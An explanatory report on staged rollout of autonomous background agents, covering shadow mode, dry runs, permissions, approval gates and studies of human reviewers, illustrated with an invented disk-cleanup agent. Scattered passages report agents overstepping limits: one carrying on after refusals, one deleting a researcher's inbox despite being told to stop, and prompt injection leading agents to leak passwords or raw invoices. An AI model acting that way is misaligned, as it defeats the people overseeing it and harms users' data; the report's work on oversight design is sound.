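# Staged rollout of autonomous background agents: supervised and disarmed first, trusted to act alone later

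## What a background agent is, and the stages by which it gains freedom

A background agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that plans and carries out multi-step work without a person following each step. It often starts on a schedule or in response to an event, and it may run for hours before anyone looks at the result. Staged rollout means starting such an agent under supervision and without the power to change anything, then giving it more freedom step by step with human permission. The practice has no standard vocabulary. People who build these systems mostly call the early stages shadow mode, review mode or a dry run, and the whole progression graduated or progressive autonomy. The terms below are plainer, and each has a single meaning.

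### From chatbot to background agent

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, states that there is no consensus on the definition of an agent and instead lists the usual parts. The central part is a model, which in most current agents is a large language model of the kind behind chatbots. The agent also has instructions in ordinary language that describe its job and its limits, and often a memory of earlier work. Its tools are pieces of software that let it search a database, write a file or make a payment. The model reads its instructions, picks a tool, reads the result and picks again until it determines that the job is finished. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent simply as an AI system with tools it can use to take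 actions.

Ordinary software around the model runs the tool calls, keeps the logs and blocks actions the agent isn't permitted to take. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) call this layer the harness and argue that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changes around the model rather than to it. The harness also enforces permissions, which are rules about which tools an agent can use and on what. For example, a credential might allow an agent to list files but not delete them. Because permissions sit outside the model, an organisation can widen or narrow them in an afternoon without retraining it, and staged rollout depends on this ability.

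A background agent starts work when a trigger fires, whereas a chatbot waits for someone to type. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, users can save a set of instructions as a task that runs at a chosen hour, when another program calls it, or when something happens in a code repository. The task runs on remote servers, so it continues when the user's laptop is shut. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, gives the example of a job that starts at 2 a.m., takes the top bug from a team's list, attempts a fix and leaves a draft. Agents like this are idle most of the time, even those sold as "always on". Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which an event starts the agent, and the agent does a stretch of work, saves what it will need later and goes idle again.

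The storage agent is an invented example. It works for a company that rents storage from a cloud provider. When the company's engineers shut down a server, its disk tends to remain and keep costing money every month. Each night at two o'clock, the agent lists the company's disks, works out which ones nobody uses any more, and deletes them. Most nights this is routine, useful work. Finding unused disks is harmless, but deletion is permanent unless someone kept a copy, and a disk that nobody has touched for eleven months may hold files that the accountants open once a year.

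### What an agent can reach, and whether it must ask

An agent's freedom has at least two parts: what it can access, and whether it has to ask permission before it acts.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes two separate settings. The sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent can touch, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. Users can combine the two in different ways, so a single scale of autonomy would be misleading. Codex with read-only access and a policy of never asking suits automated checks on code, because it cannot alter the files it reads. If the sandbox is removed and the policy stays the same, OpenAI labels the setting dangerous and does not recommend it.

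Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, draw a similar line between agency and autonomy. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs all day behind an application without supervision, has very little agency and a great deal of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps consulting its user is the reverse. Autonomy, in their sense and here, is how far an agent's designers meant it to work without its user's involvement. It is therefore a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can have a lot if its task is simple and well defined. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, follows them in holding that capability tests alone are not enough to measure autonomy.

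IMDA uses a slightly different split, in which "action-space" is the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow, and "autonomy" covers both how much the agent works out for itself and how often a person steps in. An agent that follows a fixed written procedure therefore has less autonomy than one told to use its judgement, even if neither ever consults a person. The storage agent would have less autonomy under the order "delete disks that have been detached for ninety days" than under "delete disks nobody needs". The looser order gives the agent many more ways to be wrong, so an engineer would want to see a longer record before trusting it.

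Requiring an agent to ask for approval also helps little unless someone is there to answer. An approval prompt is a request to allow or refuse one specific action before it runs. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* explains that when a background Claude Code session needs such a decision, its icon turns yellow, its status becomes "Needs input", and it waits. This is a small interruption during the day, but overnight it stops the job until someone answers in the morning. A company that wants the work done overnight has to let the agent take some actions without asking, or have a separate model answer its requests in the person's place.

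### Four combinations

An agent is attended when someone present can see, approve or stop what it does, and unattended when nobody is available to answer or intervene in time. It is disarmed when it can read, reason and propose but is technically unable to change anything outside its own workspace, and armed when it has the permissions and credentials that let its actions take effect. These two distinctions combine to give four categories, which are this report's own and not an established scheme.

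| | Disarmed | Armed |
|---|---|---|
| Attended | An engineer starts the storage agent in the afternoon and follows along. Its credentials let it list disks and nothing more. It proposes deletions, and the engineer picks holes in the list. | The engineer is at the screen and the agent can delete. It asks before each disk, or it works through an agreed batch while she watches, ready to stop it. |
| Unattended | The agent runs at 2 a.m. and writes down which disks it would have deleted. The engineer reads the list in the morning. Every disk is still there. | The agent runs at 2 a.m. and deletes. The engineer finds out from the log what has gone. |

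The definition's words "technically unable" are strict. An agent that has only been told not to delete anything is not disarmed, because the model may misread the instruction or lose track of it. In its advice on one open-source agent, IMDA likewise prefers system-enforced approvals to rules in the prompt, which an agent can bypass or "forget".

Shipped products do not always fit into one cell. A Claude Code scheduled task normally puts its changes on a separate branch of the code, where they wait for someone to merge them. This default looks close to disarmed, but the user's instructions can send the changes to another branch, so anyone who wants a real barrier has to set it in the repository's rules. The defaults for outside services are closer to armed. According to Anthropic, a new task includes every service the user has connected, and Claude can write to those services as well as read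 from them unless the user removes them.

### Two routes across the table

In a staged rollout, the agent starts out attended and disarmed, and the goal is for it to run unattended and armed. Its operators can either remove the human supervisor first or give the agent credentials first.

Suppose the company removes the person first and runs the storage agent alone at night for some weeks with read-only credentials, while the engineers compare its lists with what they know. This tests the agent's judgement on many real disks, and a wrong entry destroys nothing. It also tests the mechanics of running alone, such as whether the job starts and what it does when a login has expired. It cannot test the deletion itself, where the command might fail halfway or the loss of a disk might break a report that another team runs on Mondays.

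If the company gives the agent credentials before letting it run unsupervised, an engineer still watches it work, and the early tests measure the effects of its actions. For example, the agent deletes three disks and the team waits to see whether anything breaks. The sample is small because it is limited by how long the engineer is willing to watch. Her presence also distorts the results. She answers the agent's questions and stops mistakes before they do harm, so the tests don't show whether the agent does well without her.

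Both routes have an awkward last step. If the person leaves first, the agent makes its first real deletion with nobody there, and if the credentials come first, the agent already has the power to delete on its first night alone. A more careful company could use all four combinations of supervision and credentials. After the supervised stage without credentials, the agent would work nights alone, still without credentials, then return to the engineer's supervision for its first real deletions, and only then work nights alone with the power to delete. This takes more of people's time, which is probably not worthwhile for an action that anyone can undo in a minute but probably is for deleting disks.

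An agent can also gain freedom over some parts of its job before others. IMDA reports that Dayos, an automation company, gave its internal IT requests to an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step.

- Password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, go through without an engineer. The employee who asked confirms the fix, and a reviewer audits a sample later.
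- For another 30%, such as diagnosing a failed connection between systems, the agent writes up a proposed fix and an engineer has to sign off.
- The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

Each of these groups is roughly an action class, a set of actions that have similar effects and risks and that an organisation judges on the class's own record. Promotion gives an agent more freedom for one action class, and demotion gives it less. The company assigned the Dayos agent's starting position from a risk assessment, not through promotion.

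### The roles left for a person

Scales of automation are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work to today's levels of driving automation. It adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who name each level after the user's role. They illustrate all five with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the agent's model and tools constant.

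As an operator, the user plans and does the research, and the agent offers search terms or summaries. As a collaborator, the user edits a shared plan, does some of the work, such as the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any moment. As a consultant, the user comments, states preferences and can pause the work, but the agent leads and the user may be unable to take direct control. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action, and can specify in advance which actions need approval. As an observer, the user can read the activity log, but their only control is an emergency off-switch.

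The user of a background agent is mainly an approver or an observer, since the other roles need the user around during the work. If the storage agent asks before each deletion, the engineer is an approver. If it deletes alone while she sleeps, she is an observer. The scale measures how involved the user is, not what the agent can do, so a storage agent that writes lists overnight is at the same level as one that deletes disks overnight. Feng and colleagues think the risks of the observer level may outweigh its benefits in most cases. But they partly allow for differences in what an agent can do, accepting that careful development may be justified in a closed environment where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world, which is close to the unattended and disarmed cell.

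Such a scale describes the levels but doesn't specify when an agent should move between them. Weber and Taneja (2026) make this criticism of Feng and colleagues in *The Digital Apprentice*. They have an interest in making it, since their own contribution is a set of rules for moving between levels. Their agent starts by only observing, with no outside effects. After a period of observation, it needs only a person's authorisation to start drafting. Each later promotion requires both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation.

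The complaint is still mostly fair, because neither the test nor the certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would let the company work out how many good nights the storage agent needs before it may delete anything. In the test, an agent attempts benchmark tasks with no help and then, if it falls short, with more and more user involvement until it passes. This measures the least involvement the agent needs to succeed. But the test takes place before deployment, and it starts from full autonomy and works down, the opposite of a staged rollout. The certificates would come from an outside body, cap an agent's level, and need renewal whenever its tools or surroundings change.

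### Why the question has become pressing

Agents now work alone for longer. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though it fell somewhat after mid-January. The typical stretch stayed at around 45 seconds, so the rise reflects only the most ambitious uses. The measurements cover interactive sessions, not jobs that start on a schedule with nobody at the keyboard. Those jobs are getting cheaper to run. Anthropic reports that its Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks.

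People are already giving agents more freedom, largely by habit. Claude Code asks before each action by default, yet Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned this off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Some of this may be people changing a default they never liked. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they are still watching. That may well be true of people at their desks, but nobody interrupts a job that runs at two in the morning, so any trust in it has to come from the earlier stages.

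## Disarmed operation: the agent decides but cannot act

A disarmed agent can still change things inside its own workspace, so what it can affect depends on where its operators set the workspace's boundary. A coding agent that can wipe a throwaway machine but cannot change the company's live systems is armed only on that machine. Sending a message also counts as a change, so an agent that can email customers is armed for email even if it cannot touch a server.

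An agent can also do damage through what it reads. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes the security design of the company's agent workflows, gives the example of an attacker who hides instructions in a web page or bug report. This attack, called prompt injection, can lead an agent to find passwords and upload them to the web. A disarmed agent therefore needs limits on where it can send data as well as on what it can write.

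### Six forms of disarming

An operator can disarm an agent in several ways, and real deployments often combine them. The table shows how each one applies to the storage agent.

| Form | What the storage agent does | What the company learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off by default | Nothing, until an engineer enables it | That someone chose to turn it on | Everything about its judgement |
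| Replay on past cases | Works through an old inventory and lists the disks it would have deleted | Whether anyone used those disks later | How it copes with tonight's data and tonight's faults |
| Shadow mode | Runs every night on the live inventory and writes a list that nobody acts on | How often it agrees with the engineers, who go on cleaning up by hand | Whether the engineers were right |
| Dry run | Goes through the whole job, but each deletion becomes a printed preview | The exact command and the exact disk | Whether the command would have worked |
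| Read-only access | Investigates with a login that can list disks and nothing else | What it looks at and what it concludes | Any step that depends on a successful deletion |
| Proposals that a person carries out | Files a ticket, and an engineer deletes the disk | Whether the proposal is good enough to act on, and what the deletion does | Whether the agent could have done it alone |

ContextRelay's *Autonomy, idle scanner, and safe automation* documents a small tool with a scanner that looks for useful work when a user's coding agents are idle. The scanner is off by default, which reveals nothing about the agent but means that somebody has to decide to turn it on. On its "suggest" setting it only records ideas, and the documentation recommends watching those for a while before allowing more. On "act" it can start a helper if the user has also turned on a separate switch, but the helper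 can only read unless it is given further permissions. This work has a default budget of one dollar a session, because even a read-only agent costs money to run.

The advantage of replay over live tests is that the company already knows what happened next. For example, the accountants open one disk only once a year. During a month of shadow running, the agent might list that disk every night, the engineers might agree, and nobody would notice the mistake. If the agent gets the inventory from fourteen months ago instead, the access logs since then will show the accountants opening the disk. The company must have kept the old inventory and the logs, and it must hide everything after the chosen date from the agent.

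Shadow mode only works if the engineers don't see the agent's list before they make their own choices. It also measures agreement rather than correctness. If the engineers tend to delete anything that looks old, an agent that does the same will score well.

A dry run lets a team inspect individual actions more closely. In GitHub's *Staged Mode*, a workflow runs to the end but only previews the issues, comments and pull requests it would have created, including their titles, text and labels. A team can arm one class of action at a time, for example by posting real comments while keeping pull requests in preview. GitHub suggests triggering the workflow on a real event, reading the preview, adjusting the instructions and repeating until the output looks right. If a team does this with only three or four events, the resulting instructions may not work well for others.

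When a person carries out the agent's proposals, the company can see their real effects, but a careful person also corrects them first. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a reviewer who approves every database query after correcting its time window or target. The approval rate is 100%, even though an agent acting alone would have made the same mistake every time. The record therefore has to include what the person changed.

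### Shadow, trial and production in CHAP

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common message format for people and agents who share work. When a reviewer edits an agent's draft, the system can store the edit, the reviewer's reason, and a flag for whether the reviewer refined the agent's decision or replaced it. For the storage agent, rewording a ticket would be a refinement and striking a disk off the list would be a replacement. Frequent replacements suggest poor judgement, which better wording won't fix.

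CHAP, which is still a draft, also defines three modes. In shadow mode, the system records the agent's output but does not deliver it. In trial mode, it can deliver the output, but a person reviews every result. (For deletions, this is safe only if the review comes before delivery.) In production mode, the organisation's policy determines how much review there is. In the example policy, high-stakes tasks and any output with model confidence below 0.70 still get a full review. Other outputs get a spot check if confidence is between 0.70 and 0.85, and a sample check or none if it is higher. Shahid and colleagues leave the operator to check whether the model's confidence figures are reliable.

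Their example rule for promotion shows how a shadow record can look better than it is. The rule requires:

- a minimum number of tasks
- no critical incidents and no policy violations
- low rates of correction and rejection
- a rate of abstention within the expected range
- sign-off by a person.

But under the example policy, the agent's output in shadow mode is only recorded. If nobody reviews that output, nobody corrects or rejects it, and unused output is unlikely to cause an incident, so an agent could meet several of these conditions because it was ignored. Shahid and colleagues recommend agreement with human decisions as evidence for promotion, but the example rule doesn't include it, so an operator using shadow mode would have to add it.

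### Replay and supervised stages for crisis maps

Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, propose a longer sequence for agents that turn satellite images into maps for disaster response. Rescue teams act on these maps, so a confident wrong map does more harm than a late one. An agent would have to pass five stages:

1. **Benchmark.** The agent attempts prepared tasks several times each, including some that the data cannot answer.
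2. **Replay.** It works on past emergencies. Public archives hold the dated requests, the images available at the time and the maps that analysts delivered.
3. **Shadow.** It works on live emergencies, but nobody releases its maps.
4. **Supervised.** Its maps enter the quality control that already exists for maps made by people.
5. **Conditional.** It acts alone on low-consequence parts of the job, and loses that freedom if its performance drifts.

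Mapping services already have an independent body check their analysts' work. In the fourth stage, the agent's work gets the same check, and the service can count how many maps fail and measure how much effort the corrections take.

Unsolvable tasks would be worth including in other tests, because accuracy on solvable tasks is a poor measure of whether an agent stops when it should. On one benchmark that Angelidis and colleagues re-examined, Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the solvable tasks but rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones, while OpenAI's o4-mini rejected 90%. Both models date from 2025, so these figures may no longer matter much. The storage company could run a similar test by removing the access logs for some disks, so that the right answer for those disks is "cannot tell."

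The sequence is a proposal that nobody has yet shown to work. Angelidis and colleagues report that no replay or shadow study of such an agent has been published. They also judge that no agent has formally passed even the first stage, because none of the twelve benchmark studies they examined measures both reliability over repeated runs and willingness to decline.

### Permissions and run modes in Azure SRE Agent

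Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent helps keep software running in the Azure cloud. It investigates alerts and can restart services or resize machines. Microsoft's *Run Modes* separates the agent's permissions from its run mode, much as Codex separates its sandbox from its approval policy. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action for an administrator to approve or deny. In Autonomous mode, it acts and then reports.

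Only permissions can disarm the agent. By default, Microsoft gives it a Reader role, which lets it view resources but not change them, and a customer has to grant anything more. An agent with the Reader role is therefore close to disarmed even in Autonomous mode. An agent with write permissions is armed even in Review mode, although it needs consent before it acts.

The gate also covers only changes to Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails and post to Teams without approval unless the customer sets up separate rules. The Reader role has exceptions too. When a customer creates an agent, Microsoft also assigns it a role that lets it acknowledge and close monitoring alerts, so an agent that cannot restart a failing server may still be able to close the alert about it. According to a later version of Microsoft's documentation, an agent that lacks a permission can also ask to use the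 user's. Nobody is there to approve that request at two in the morning, but during the day a user can let the agent act with a single click.

A new agent defaults to Review mode, but its background work (scheduled tasks and incident response plans) defaults to Autonomous. In an older version of Microsoft's documentation, response plans started in Review, under an agent-wide ceiling also set to Review. The agent-wide mode is now mostly a fallback for tasks without their own mode. A customer who remembers only that Review is the default could easily schedule a nightly job that runs without asking for approval. That mistake is fairly harmless if the agent still has only the Reader role, which is a good reason to set permissions separately from run modes.

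With this product, Microsoft blocks delete commands in every mode and directs users to the Azure website to delete resources themselves. The storage agent could find unused disks and open a ticket for each, but it could never progress to deleting them, however good its record became.

### The pull request as a hard case

A pull request proposes changes to shared code, which take effect only when someone merges them. A coding agent that submits its work as pull requests can therefore work alone all night without changing the live product.

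The payments company Stripe runs agents of this kind, which it calls minions. According to Stripe's *Minions*, an engineer usually starts one from a chat message, and the agent works without further contact until it has a pull request ready for review. If the engineer likes the result, another engineer reviews it. By the second part of Stripe's *Minions*, engineers were merging over 1,300 of these pull requests a week, up from 1,000. Agents write all the code in them, and people review every pull request.

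Stripe's minions have full permissions on their own machines and never stop for approval. Stripe can allow this because each one runs on an isolated development machine with no access to production services or real user data, so a mistake damages only one easily replaced machine. Separate controls keep the agents from using their other tools destructively. Stripe built the machines long before coding agents existed, for its human engineers, who also needed somewhere safe to experiment.

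A minion thus runs unattended, armed on its own machine but disarmed towards production. It can still have some effect beyond its machine. When it submits code for testing, other machines run that code before any person has read it. Pull requests also take up reviewers' time even if nobody merges them. GitHub treats a flood of pointless ones as a threat, and its workflows let a team cap the number an agent can open in one run.

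A pull request is in one respect the best available way to disarm an agent, because the agent proposes the exact change and automated tests can check it before a person looks at it. Stripe has over three million such tests and picks the relevant ones for each change. The deletion of a disk can't be tested as thoroughly without deleting something. But once a pull request is merged, its code runs with all the powers of the system it belongs to, which at Stripe moves more than $1 trillion a year, so safety depends heavily on whether reviewers really read what they approve.

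The weekly total doesn't show how reliable the minions are, because neither Stripe nor InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly* (2026) gives the number of runs that produced something nobody wanted. InfoQ reports that the minions do best on well-defined jobs such as configuration changes and minor code cleanup, so their record is mainly evidence about that kind of work.

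### Why the barrier has to be outside the agent

A disarmed trial is partly meant to test how well an agent follows instructions, so it cannot rely on instructions for safety. GitHub's engineers assume that an agent will try to write things it shouldn't. In Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) opened as a public preview in June, the agent has read-only permissions by default and runs in a sandbox. GitHub keeps the passwords for outside services in separate containers that the agent cannot open. To create an issue, the agent has to put a request in a buffer. After the agent exits, ordinary programs check whether the team allowed that kind of change, whether there are too many requests and whether the text contains secrets.

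Whatever passes these checks takes effect without a person's approval. The agent cannot write, but the workflow can, so a team that wants to disarm the whole workflow must also turn on Staged Mode. Staged Mode replaces all built-in kinds of output with previews, but a custom output, such as a Slack message, still goes out unless the team's own code checks whether the mode is on and holds the message back.

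Putting an agent in "shadow" mode does not prevent it from acting either. Shahid and colleagues state that CHAP does not secure outside tools or application secrets. If the storage agent's login still allowed deletion, it could delete a disk directly while in shadow mode, without sending any CHAP message.

An effective gate sits on every path between a proposal and its execution. Fatmi (2026), who presents a design for such a gate in *Faramesh*, argues that it should also fail closed, meaning that the action does not happen if the policy is missing, the check times out or the gate breaks. A gate that fails open behaves the same way when everything is working, but lets the action through in those cases.

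Jarmak built an approval queue meant to hold certain actions until a person had decided on them. Some components were missing and scripts could bypass the queue, so a refusal would not necessarily have stopped the action.

An approved action runs whether or not the gate works, so the test for this fault has to be a refusal. The storage company could create a worthless disk, have the agent propose deleting it, refuse the proposal, and check an hour later that the disk is still there. Then it could repeat the test with the approval service switched off, with no answer, with an expired approval, and with a proposal that someone edited after approving it. The disk should still be there every time. Jarmak recommends doing this in a contained environment, because a failed test on a live system would be an incident.

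### What a clean record leaves out

The main objection to disarmed testing is that it can't show how an agent responds to the results of its own actions. In an example from Microsoft, its agent restarts a service and then confirms that memory use has fallen from 94% to 42%. With read-only access, the agent would only recommend the restart, and testers wouldn't learn whether it can recognise a restart that failed.

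A dry run tests later steps least realistically, because they depend on earlier steps that never took effect. Suppose the storage agent should delete a disk, then remove its backups, then update the inventory. In a dry run, it chooses how to do the second and third steps while the disk still exists. Agents also do worst on long sequences. On one disaster-mapping benchmark, Angelidis and colleagues found that the gap between an expert's sequence of steps and the best of five agents grew from 7 percentage points on tasks with two or three tool calls to 56 points on tasks with eleven or more. A disarmed trial that ends at the first write would miss much of this weakness on long tasks.

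Disarmed operation also cannot test how the agent recovers from a crash during a deletion, because a disarmed agent never leaves a deletion half-finished. Jarmak describes a program that dies after an outside system has carried out its request but before the program has recorded the result. Its replacement finds an unfinished job and tries again. For the storage agent this is usually harmless, because the disk is already gone. But if an engineer has since created a new disk with the same name, the second attempt might delete the new disk.

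Repeated proposals can make the record look like more evidence than it is. A disarmed agent deletes nothing, so the same disks are there the next night. If it lists the same forty disks for thirty nights, the log will contain 1,200 correct proposals about only forty disks. Once the agent is armed, each night's deletions change what it finds the next night.

Disarmed testing makes it easy to check whether an agent gives the same answer twice. The company can run one inventory five times and compare the lists. Angelidis and colleagues would score this with pass^k, the probability that k separate runs are all correct. If c of n runs were correct, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the c correct runs, divided by the number of ways to choose k of all n runs. An agent that gets four of five runs right scores 0.8 for one run, 0.6 for two runs and zero for five. Only one of the twelve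 benchmark studies they examined repeated its runs.

The objection is right about clean records, but a bad record is still very informative. If the storage agent lists the payroll disk even once, the company learns that the agent isn't ready without any harm being done.

The usual reply to the objection is to follow disarmed testing with small, reversible trials. Microsoft recommends giving its agent write access to a single resource at first. *Agent libOS* (2026), which proposes a software layer for running agents, takes a similarly small step with an AI component that assesses approval requests. The component is off by default. In shadow mode, it records what it would have decided but cannot affect anything. The first permissions it can issue are short-lived, work only once, and cover a fixed list of low-risk read and compare operations.

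The company could have the storage agent quarantine disks instead of deleting them, cutting off access but keeping the data for thirty days. It could start with five disks a night in one department. If a report breaks, an engineer can restore the disk in a minute. The company can also create twenty worthless disks, let the agent delete them, and shut the agent down halfway through to see how it recovers. These trials test most of what the disarmed stage could not.

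They don't help with the accountants, who may not look for their disk until ten months after the quarantine has ended. To catch that mistake, the company needs the replay on old inventories, or a quarantine of more than a year, which would use up much of the money it hoped to save. A good record in quarantine is also only limited evidence that the agent can be trusted to delete disks. Jarmak argues that hundreds of clean service restarts don't show whether an agent can safely change passwords. Quarantine and deletion are more alike than those two tasks, because the agent picks the disks in the same way for both, but only deletion is permanent. The company could reasonably let the agent fill the quarantine every night and have an engineer empty it once a month.

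## Attended operation: what a person watching the agent catches

Once an agent can delete things, most teams want somebody to watch it for a while. Watching only helps if that person can see an action before it takes effect, understand what it will do, refuse it, and stop the agent partway through a job. Any of these can fail even while the person is watching.

Actions are hard to see when an agent hands parts of a job to other agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), and one said of such sub-agents that "you can't really perceive" what they are doing. It is also hard to tell what a command will do when the prompt shows the command without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code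 the script contains to run.

A refusal may not be enough either, because agents look for another way to finish the job. Another practitioner refused several requests during a debugging session, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on. The practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. If the engineer refuses to let the storage agent delete a disk and the agent empties it instead, the data is still lost.

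Interrupting an agent can also fail. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

### Approving actions, approving plans, and watching

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits in advance, planned jobs with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed its results. A developer who sets limits, walks away and checks the result later has supervised the agent, but the run was unattended.

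An engineer who stays with the agent can supervise it in several ways. If the storage agent proposes deleting forty disks, she can answer forty approval prompts. She can also approve a plan, which here means one list of disks and the rule that picked them. Or she can let the agent work while she watches the log, ready to stop it. By the time she stops it, the agent has probably deleted at least one wrong disk, so watching suits slow jobs and actions that someone can undo.

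Products combine these methods. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin asks the person to approve its plan and then the finished pull request. Some tools also let the person edit an action before approving it, which leaves a record of what was wrong with it.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer called auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), includes an experiment on how well people do the same job.

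Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded what each tester did.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

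The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, part of the drop could come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly get through more prompts.

With this many testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. The bigger doubt is whether the setting resembles real work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose and less idea of what was normal there. This probably made them less careful than a developer on her own project. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product that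 did better.

### Why other experiments find better reviewers

In Yan's experiment, people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The 34 who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the user's request. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), reviewers who saw only a short description of each action still refused 45% of the unsafe ones.

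These people had an easier job than Anthropic's testers and were probably no sharper. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were out of bounds, as were half of the requests in the other experiment, so anyone who paid attention soon learned that refusing was normal. Nobody had to judge more than 18 actions, and judging them was their only task. Anthropic's testers met one bad command among dozens of ordinary ones while they were busy with something else.

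How many bad actions people catch also depends on what counts as bad. In Yan's experiment, 88% of the people asked to approve each action allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which few would call dangerous. Only 21% allowed a public post about the user's travels, but 35% let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

The 13.6% figure is therefore a rough guide to what happens when danger is rare and the reviewer is busy, not a fixed limit on human attention. Unfortunately, a good agent creates those conditions because it seldom proposes anything dangerous.

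### Where to put the question

Anthropic found that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. This is weak evidence of careless clicking, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The experiment is much better evidence, because the right answer there was always to refuse.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

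When Claude presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time. In most of those cases the user probably hasn't caught a danger, and may just want something else built. But the rejections show that people read the plans and have opinions about them.

This fits how people divide the work with an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which a model attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which command to run. An agent that asks a person to approve a single command is therefore asking about work the person has mostly handed over.

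A team that can ask only a few questions should ask them where the person watching has an opinion, which is usually about the plan. Developers seem to be learning this. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who put their effort into a detailed plan so that they can stop monitoring. One of them had agents run "for days without interruption", which left the plan as the only attended part of the job.

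Reviewing a plan cannot catch what goes wrong later. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The original plan was fine, and the final request looks fine too because the user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary.

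The storage company can partly address this by having the harness restrict the agent to its plan. Once the engineer approves the list, the agent proceeds with those disks without asking again. If it tries to touch anything else, the harness stops the job and prompts her. She then sees one list and a few exceptions instead of forty prompts, and the exceptions are unusual enough to make her look. She may still stop reading the list after a few weeks of good ones.

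### What experienced users do

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that experienced users of Claude Code switch off its approval prompts more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, since users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent work without approval intervene when it goes wrong. Data from Anthropic's own staff offer some support for the idea that less intervention can be harmless. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

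The same pattern could also mean that people stop checking and step in only when something annoys them. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also stopped it because they had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds. Preventing a dangerous action was not among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have done so.

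Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Software is also unusually easy to supervise from a distance, because a developer can test the result before releasing it.

The study counts interventions but cannot count mistakes that nobody noticed. The survey by Salerno and colleagues suggests that both readings are partly true. Among their respondents, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, but 40.2% said they sometimes let agents run with little active monitoring, and 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests. Experienced users probably steer the work better and check individual actions less.

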